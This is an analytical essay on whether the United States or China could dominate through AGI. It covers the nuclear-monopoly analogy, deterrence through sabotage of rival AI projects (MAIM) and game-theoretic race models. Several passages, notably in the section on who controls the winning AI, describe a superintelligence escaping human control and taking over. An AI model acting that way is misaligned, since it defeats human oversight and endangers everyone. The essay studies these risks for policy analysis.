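CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, leaves aside whether AGI is coming. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the United States or China might gain or lose from it. Stokes proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
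- new military capabilities
- AI that pursues the wrong goals on a large scale or escapes human control
- the political effects that follow from all this, at home and abroad.

The fourth mechanism would hurt the country that built the AI, and the fifth easily could. If AGI put millions of Americans out of work, for example, the United States could lead in AI but be too divided to use it.

Stokes finds that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which could prove unworkable in some cases. For instance, an AGI might design an excellent missile for a country that has too few rocket motor plants. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly predicts that AGI will bring strategic surprise only if armed forces integrate it into their existing capabilities.

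Stokes also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Dominance would have to come in the third phase, which might be very short. The phases could also blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, and the two governments might then disagree about which phase they were in. Among other things, Stokes advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if a country that comes second can still compete.

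### The American nuclear monopoly

In modern times, only one country has had a revolutionary weapon to itself. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. This gave the United States a lead of just over four years, several times as long as any it is likely to have in AI. One American option at the time, according to Dialogue Review, was to build up the arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and, if necessary, strike first.

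This did not happen, and the Soviet Union did not act as if it would. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviets tightened their hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Each was about as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, and a large team needed around two days to assemble one. Only a few dozen bombers could carry them, and those would have had to fly from foreign bases past Soviet fighters. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The Soviet Union had survived worse losses in 1941 and 1942, and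 the committee did not expect the attack to make it surrender.

American leaders were also unwilling to start such a war, though a number of prominent people, including some senior officers, called for one. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's later objection that there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Soviet spies had helped shorten the work by copying American plans.

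*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that the United States' four-year lead in nuclear weapons probably was a decisive strategic advantage, since by 1950 it had more than 100 weapons that could kill far more cheaply than conventional bombing. On this view, the country could have dominated the world but chose not to. A reply to the paper adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on what the leading country is willing to do. The argument is fairly good for 1950, but the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb by then, and for most of its monopoly the United States lacked both the means and the will to dominate the world.

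AI differs from the bomb in two ways that make dominance more likely than nuclear history suggests. Making enough plutonium for a large arsenal took years, whereas a company can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns within days. AI also already helps to build its successors, which atomic bombs did not, so a lead in AI might grow in a way that the nuclear lead could not.

Other factors make dominance less likely. The leader's rivals in AI are only months behind, and they can learn from its published work and products. Above all, China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons and Russia has thousands, whereas the Soviet Union had none in 1945, so a country trying to dominate through AI today starts from a harder position than the United States did then. Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach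 superintelligence. He says that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may be no more able to keep a monopoly than it was with the bomb.

### Would AI short of superintelligence be enough?

The first country to reach advanced AI might dominate countries without nuclear weapons. Superior drones helped Azerbaijan take the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects the first users of better battlefield AI to win similar wars. They might even take marginal territory from a nuclear power that did not care enough to risk a nuclear war over it. A country with much better AI could therefore coerce many of its neighbours well before anyone built a superintelligence.

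Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary in others, and show how a modest advantage in planning could suddenly matter. In their example, an enemy offers an army a tempting new supply route that leads to disaster six decisions later. Commanders will accept if their AI can reliably plan only five decisions ahead, but will see the trap if it can plan seven ahead. Improving from three decisions to five would not help the army, but improving from five to seven could save it. Small differences in AI could decide battles in this way, though the loser would learn to distrust tempting offers.

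A country also has to be able to use its AI. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would need to redirect its computing power to a national emergency. The United States has several times China's compute, but private companies own most of it and use it to serve paying customers. In a two-week crisis, a country that could redirect its chips in three days might do better than one that had more chips but took longer to redirect them.

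None of this would give anyone power over a major nuclear state. Gaining such power would require breakthroughs in finding submarines, tracking launchers, stopping missiles and disabling communications, all at about the same time and without the rival noticing. AI that was excellent at one of these and mediocre at the rest would not be enough. Such an advantage probably requires something close to superintelligence and a lead of years.

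Aschenbrenner's record on other questions is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the 2024 forecasts with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The case for dominance depends on both kinds of forecast being right, since a government would have to take charge of the technology, pay for the weapons and decide to use them.

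### Who would control the winning AI?

People who say a country would win usually mean its government, but American companies build the leading models and sell them to customers around the world. KatjaGrace points out that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies. To dominate through AI, the US government would have to take control of the best systems and keep others from using them.

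If a government did take control, power might end up with very few people. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police who were willing to obey them. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic forces would not need them and could rule without fear of a coup or revolt. He is writing about authoritarian states, but the same would be true of any government that replaced its soldiers with machines controlled by one person. If the winning country did this, its citizens could have no more freedom than those of the losing country.

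The AI might also not obey anyone. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could turn a world of independent states into a hierarchy, and that it would be at the top if it escaped human control. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it to take over than a group of humans would be. A system that could outwit every general, engineer and spy in a rival country could presumably outwit those in its own. So the more completely it could defeat the rival, the more its owners would depend on it having the goals they intended.

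## What might a rival do rather than fall behind?

A government has a reason to act first if it expects a rival to dominate it soon, even if that expectation is wrong. It could sabotage the rival's AI projects, copy them, or start a war while it still has a fair chance of winning. It could also decide that coming second is acceptable.

### Why each side assumes the worst

In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma arises because a state's neighbours can't tell whether its new weapons are for defence or attack. They prepare for the worse possibility and arm too, which seems to confirm the first state's fears.

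AI makes it harder to tell defence from attack. The owner of a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair their own systems or break into someone else's. Outsiders also have trouble seeing what AI a country has. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that the nuclear powers could count one another's missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in code, data and private computing clusters.

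Private companies do most AI development, but foreign governments may not see them as separate from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites evidence that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

### Why a state might fight before it is weaker

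In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight, since war harms both sides and they could in principle agree on the likely result beforehand. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that expects to be weaker later may fight now, because the rising state cannot commit to being generous once it is stronger.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from a war and would do better to split the stake evenly. But if the country that leads in AI keeps improving its systems, its rival's chance of winning will fall to 10%. The leader could then expect 90 − 15 = 75 from a war, so it would concede at most 25. The rival does better by fighting now, when it can expect 35. Both countries would prefer a peaceful deal in which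 the leader promises the rival 40, but nobody could force the leader to keep that promise.

In general, the rival is better off fighting now, however generous it expects the leader to be later, if

$$(p - q)\,S > 2c$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning now, $q$ its chance later, $S$ the value of the stake and $c$ the cost of war to each side. In the example, 40 is more than 30. If the rival's chance fell only to 20% or above, the leader could at least afford to offer enough to keep the peace.

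If a nuclear war meant a loss of 60 for each side, no fall from 50% could make it worth starting. This is the main reason to doubt that China or the United States would deliberately go to war over AI. The doubt is weaker if a government thinks its survival is at stake, because it then puts a much higher value on $S$. Sabotage would harm a government much less than going to war, so it might resort to sabotage to prevent a much smaller loss.

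Fearon himself thinks AGI gives states little reason to attack early, because he doubts that it could cancel a nuclear deterrent. But Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how Washington would respond to AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

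### What uncertainty does to the decision

No government knows how much AI will change its chances. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability $r$ that its chance of winning will fall to 10%, and otherwise expects to keep its 50% chance and get half the stake. If it expects 25 after a fall, waiting is worth

$$50 - 25r$$

This is less than 35 only if $r$ is above 60%. If the rival expects to get nothing after a fall, the threshold drops to 30%. The worse the rival expects to be treated after a fall, the lower the probability of a fall at which war looks better than waiting.

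Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can bring dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 12.5%, well below both thresholds.

Uncertainty can also cause wars, as Fearon explained in a 1995 article. States know more about their own strength than about their rivals' and have reasons to bluff. If each of the two countries thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this kind of mistake more likely, because estimates of AI capabilities are imprecise and a secret cyberattack may already have disabled forces that a country is counting on.

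Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive war less likely. That could change if a government saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories. They compare this possibility to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in power. They also warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because so many advanced chips come from there.

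### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If a government fears a rival's AI, it could attack that AI and leave the rest of the country alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the theory mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still retaliate.

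Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could use the result to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to start. They think this already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. In the example above, sabotage would keep the rival's chance of winning from falling to 10%, so the rival would not need to go to war.

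Intelligence agencies would first have to learn what a project is doing, which the three expect to be easy. They say an agency needs only one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, to spy on most AI companies. Later, states might allow inspections. An AI system could examine the code in a data centre and report only whether anyone there was building a forbidden model, so the inspection would not expose trade secrets.

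Each side then has to make clear what it would attack. It mainly needs to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. For example, a laboratory might build an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the laboratory would do a decade's work in a year.

If the threat fails, states would carry it out gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an example of an escalation ladder:

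1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

Sabotaging a training run is easy to hide because runs often go wrong anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but the possibility matters because no data centre above ground can survive hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars.

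Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states should not fortify their data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, so that each remained open to retaliation and neither could safely strike first. By the same logic, a country that fortifies its AI projects looks as if it is preparing a bid for dominance. They recommend putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not endanger city residents.

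### Would the threat of sabotage work?

The proposal drew a lot of criticism, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered several of the critics. One common complaint is that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is one, and that a red line can be useful without being exact. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

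This comparison is limited because a power grid failure is obvious, whereas AI can take over research one task at a time, with no particular day on which human researchers stop being needed. A government that waits for full automation may act too late, but if it acts sooner, it may be attacking ordinary software development.

Speed and secrecy make the problem harder. One critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they could inspect one another's projects. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warns that states can't see each other's progress well and that sudden jumps could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They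 are right, but this poor visibility also means that MAIM depends on a kind of inspection that does not exist yet.

The number of targets is another difficulty. Mueller observes that the American AI industry is already too large and diverse to cripple with a few small strikes. By rough arithmetic from Epoch AI's estimates, the largest American site has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while the whole country had about 14 million at the end of 2025. Destroying that site would remove less than a tenth of the total.

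Hendrycks and Khoja point to other weaknesses, including poor security at the laboratories and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A blockade would do little about the chips a country already has. Hacking seems more promising, because a company may use the same software at all its sites. But an attacker would have to keep finding ways back in after the company repaired the damage.

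Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose rival sabotages it. A state therefore has little to lose by continuing, and it might escape sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it also refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". The first point is fair, because a state that stops early also saves the money it would have spent. But the "next steps" must be something worse than sabotage, so the second point relies on the threat of war that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

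The threat of sabotage works better against the leader than against a follower. Mueller compares a country that is losing the race to a chess player who would trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If the United States and China destroyed each other's best AI projects, the United States would lose more because it is ahead. An American threat to answer sabotage with sabotage might therefore not deter China much.

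The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, that sabotage can be self-defence, and that states will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone writes down the rules. Clear rules could prevent some misunderstandings.

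But MAIM also calls for states to build more tools for sabotage, which create another security dilemma. An agency that hides malicious code in the power supply of a rival's data centre may also be able to cut power to nearby homes and military bases. If the rival finds the code during a crisis, it may reasonably conclude that a war is starting. So there is a much stronger argument that states will be tempted to sabotage AI projects than that this temptation will prevent war.

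### Could a country live with coming second?

A country that can copy the winner's AI has less reason to attack the winner. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to steal the results and then put them to better use. Sabotaging the American laboratories would then be foolish, because China would be relying on their research. If copying kept China's chance of winning at 40% in the earlier example, China could expect about 40 from a later settlement, more than the 35 it would get from fighting now.

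Export controls and better security can help the leading nation extend its lead, but if they worked perfectly, they would also remove one of the rival's best reasons to wait.

A country can also prepare for a rival with better AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep the country's options open afterwards, and they say this is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it down. If it worked, a country could survive coming second, and a government that believed this would have less reason to panic. Jackson likewise argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy.

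Much of the necessary work is unglamorous: backup communications, spare data centres, better security and the ability to rebuild. In his chapter, Mueller notes that defences have to be paid for in advance and that an attacker can target whatever they leave exposed. AI companies may also refuse to work more slowly to guard against a danger they do not believe in. Still, unlike sabotage, most of these measures threaten nobody.

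The Rideout strategy contradicts MAIM on how vulnerable AI projects should be. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be hard to disable, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the largest projects to stay vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges that a country can't maximize both protection and reassurance. Resilience seems the better choice as long as countries can't verify what their rivals are doing, because a country that stays vulnerable relies on its rival to judge correctly when an attack is justified.

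Some responses to falling behind would be more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that a weaker state losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, so that it could still retaliate after an attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as "dead hand". Such a system could discourage a surprise attack, but a false alarm might start a nuclear war.

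### Can the leader make itself less frightening?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leader in AI, could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They don't claim that reassurance is the best strategy, but they think it would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, AI might make the United States so powerful that it no longer cared about the consequences of breaking its word. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a dominant country might not need any. Second, a president who sincerely promises restraint may have a successor who does not want it, and power may change the views of the president who made the promise.

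Simply spending money to show good faith would not help, because a state that secretly planned to dominate others would spend it just as willingly. It would have even more to gain from avoiding a war until it was ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only if it keeps its word. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the United States broke its promise.

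In the earlier example, suppose the leader promises the rival 40 of the disputed 100. Once the rival's chance of winning falls to 10%, it would expect to lose 5 by fighting, so the leader could take everything. The leader would gain 40 by breaking its promise, so the assets in escrow would have to be worth more than 40 to it. If AI made the leader enormously rich, those assets might no longer be enough to make it keep its promise.

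The leader could also try to make domination impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help with it no matter who gives the order. Patell and Guest explain that this is still far off because nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to be sure that the leader had no secret second model without the restriction. Even an AI that only did ordinary science could invent something that others turned into a weapon, and it might help build a successor without such limits.

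Patell and Guest suggest starting with measures available sooner. American diplomats could regularly explain their country's intentions, so that foreign governments would notice a change. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could also change its own procedures to make misuse harder. Patell and Guest think several of these measures together might be enough, though no single one would be.

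Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence is probably true of a rival that is certain to get it soon and has shown that it wants to dominate. In the more realistic case, other countries doubt that dominance is possible and expect to catch up eventually. A modest increase in trust could then stop them from attacking, as the thresholds of 30% and 60% suggest. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours restraint and resilience on both sides over threats of preventive war.

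### Would faster development be safer?

Unlike most people who worry about a race, Kreps argues that getting through the period before AGI quickly could be safer. She thinks this is the most dangerous time, when everyone knows that something important is coming but nobody knows how close anyone else is. The longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous mistake. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

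She also expects AGI to help governments avoid wars. It could simulate how a rival might react to a blockade, for example, or show leaders that an action they consider defensive would look like an attack. If both sides used similar systems, they might at least agree on what was likely to happen next.

Kreps's argument requires moderate openness. Governments would need to see test results and the scale of training, but companies could keep their methods secret. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by hiding its progress whatever the other does. She also concedes that leaders could trust a flawed simulation too much. But she thinks a slower, fragmented path would also be dangerous, because it could produce many secret and unreliable systems that are almost AGI.

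Openness would help with only one of Fearon's two problems. It could prevent a war between countries that both overestimate their chances, but not one that starts because a country correctly foresees that it will soon be much weaker. It might even remove the doubt that had led that country to wait. Faster development would also leave less time to build decoys, move submarines or set up inspections. Kreps's case is therefore good if the leading countries reach AGI at about the same time, and much weaker if one arrives well ahead.

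### What rivals have done so far

Countries that are behind have mostly tried to catch up. Chinese companies train their models on answers from American models, rent and smuggle American chips, and make more of their own, with their government's encouragement. China has also used its control of rare earths to push back against American restrictions. The United States has tried to slow China by withholding chips, which puts pressure on a rival's AI projects without attacking them.

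The milder parts of the other proposals already exist in some form. Governments spy on one another's technology companies, which is the mildest step in MAIM. In the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China, the United States pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, though neither pledge was about AI.

The more ambitious parts of these proposals have not been put into practice. The United States and China have not agreed on an escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects, and nobody has put assets in escrow to guarantee restraint with AI. Hardware to enforce limits on what a chip may do might take several more years to develop, according to work that Patell and Guest cite. American companies are developing AI quickly, as Kreps recommends, but they have kept some of their strongest models private.

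Hendrycks and his co-authors support their argument about sabotage with comparisons to Iran's nuclear programme, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged its uranium centrifuges. They give no example of a state sabotaging a rival's AI project to stop it from getting ahead. If one has done so covertly, the victim may have blamed a bug for the failed training run.

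## Does racing make an AI disaster more likely?

Making an AI system safe takes time and computing power that its developer could otherwise use to make it more capable. Opponents of racing therefore expect competition to produce systems that escape their makers' control or that criminals can easily misuse. Supporters reply that a careful developer can protect people only by staying ahead of careless ones. Both sides make claims about incentives, so much of the debate has relied on simple mathematical models.

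### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to $m$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus $s$ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

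A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ it doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose $s$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/m$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/2$. Neither team gains from a further cut when

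$$\frac{se}{m} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{m}{2e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. If $m$ and $e$ are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If $e$ is 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance is zero.

In the first case, a team cares only about winning safely. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins safely half the time. Either team could raise its chance to about 54% by cutting its own safety to 0.9, so both have a reason to cut. By the time they stop, each wins safely only a quarter of the time.

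The table applies the formulas in the paper to other cases, with $m=1$.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

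Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing assumes it is average, but a team that knows it is weak also knows it must take risks to win. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the top two teams are. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by $e$, the enmity between teams, because at any higher level the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With $e=1$, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so a close race is much more dangerous than a lopsided one.

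Nobody can measure $m$ or $e$ for real companies or countries, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also lets each team choose only once, with no chance to react to what the others do.

### What later models changed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader does better to pause until safety research catches up, even without a government requiring it. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pausing can last.

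In the newer result, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the 2013 result, but the teams in that analysis could not respond to one another. AI companies release several models a year and watch one another closely, so the newer result probably fits them better.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories between the point where AI automates coding and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Under a common limit on their research compute, the laboratories take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Because Gan assumed the racing figures and set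 the strength of competition to match the assumed speed, the model can't show how dangerous a real race would be.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the assumed share, would lower the risk only to 54%. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the common pace. In practice, laboratories publish more slowly and less completely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

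*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between a moratorium and a race. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, but one that races while the other pauses wins 80% of the time. Racing against a pausing rival is then worthwhile only if a country that comes second loses more than 40% of the value of winning. Self-interest could favour a moratorium if second place is tolerable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers leaders who believe that second place would be infinitely bad. They would rationally remove safeguards to go faster, however large the possible disaster.

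In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. A laboratory game is very different from a government's decision, but the result suggests that the country or company in second place may need more watching than the leader.

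### Which game are the rivals playing?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back, and races only if it expects the other to. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The difference matters for policy because assurance that the other side will hold back is enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would still have a reason to race.

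Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, worked out when each description applies. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Reaching AGI first is worth $A$ and coming second is worth $B$. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost $c$ for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability $x$. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

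$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 40 and $x$ is 0.3, so the left side is 12. Each country gets 70 if both hold back. If $c$ is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 72, so both accelerate and each gets 60. If $c$ is 20, accelerating alone brings only 62, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual racing can last too, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 50 if it also accelerates and 38 if it holds back. When $c$ is 20, a country should therefore hold back only if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will.

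The calculation assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger the first created. If the second racer increased the harm by another 15, joining in would bring 35, and a country would do better to hold back even if the other raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the game. They also find that restraint is easier when countries decide repeatedly, since each can punish the other's acceleration later. That threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later chance to punish.

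The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler test. If a disaster would be $d$ times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance that a newly built superintelligence causes disaster exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that is also pausing. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning enormously, for example because they hope to use superintelligence to escape ageing and death. For that leader, $d$ would be small and the threshold high.

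Other papers also question the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence were powerful enough to give a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would also be extremely dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country can't treat the rival's choice as fixed. Root (2026), in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, but finds that shared risks to humanity could create conditions for cooperation.

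Whether a government thinks racing is worth the risk depends on how likely it believes a disaster is. A government that puts the chance at 1% may race, while one that puts it at 20% may prefer a pause. If the two are rivals, the less worried one can pressure the other into racing too. Evidence about the danger would do the most to prevent this if both governments accepted it.

### Three risks, and the case for staying ahead

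Rendall and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that a country which races to superintelligence runs three risks: its rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and the winner may lose control of what it builds. At most one country can win, so the risk of being overtaken should by itself make leaders doubt that racing will keep them safe. They consider loss of control the worst risk because it would affect everyone.

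A race leaves less time for safety research and makes the competing countries more secretive, so they are less likely to share what they learn. The outcome may also depend on the least cautious developer. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

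Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can give up some of it to work on safety, but a country in a close race can't. The 2013 model partly supports this, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. If several companies can build it anyway, a careful one among the leaders might prevent a disaster.

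Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States would want to use its lead for safety, and they find little sign of that in the Trump administration. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator as much as it hindered a Chinese one. These are good reasons not to trust a lead by itself. But they don't show that a close race would be safer, and Aschenbrenner seems to be right that it wouldn't be. Still, trying to lengthen a lead may make the rival try harder, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for safety work.

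But some precautions cost little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what it would cost American companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. Testing might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies suggested that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. Alexander allowed another 1% for stricter rules later. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

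At the rates of falling costs discussed earlier, 2% less compute sets a country back three to seven days. Alexander contrasts this with a proposal to sell China advanced chips, which by one estimate would cut the American advantage to about twofold. The comparison is persuasive for light rules, but it doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. A rule that stopped work on a new model for a month would cause a delay several times as long as everything on Alexander's list combined.

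### Is China racing to AGI?

CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mixture that is still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and may never. The government's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On general AI, the five-year plan China released in March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths". The government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project would need.

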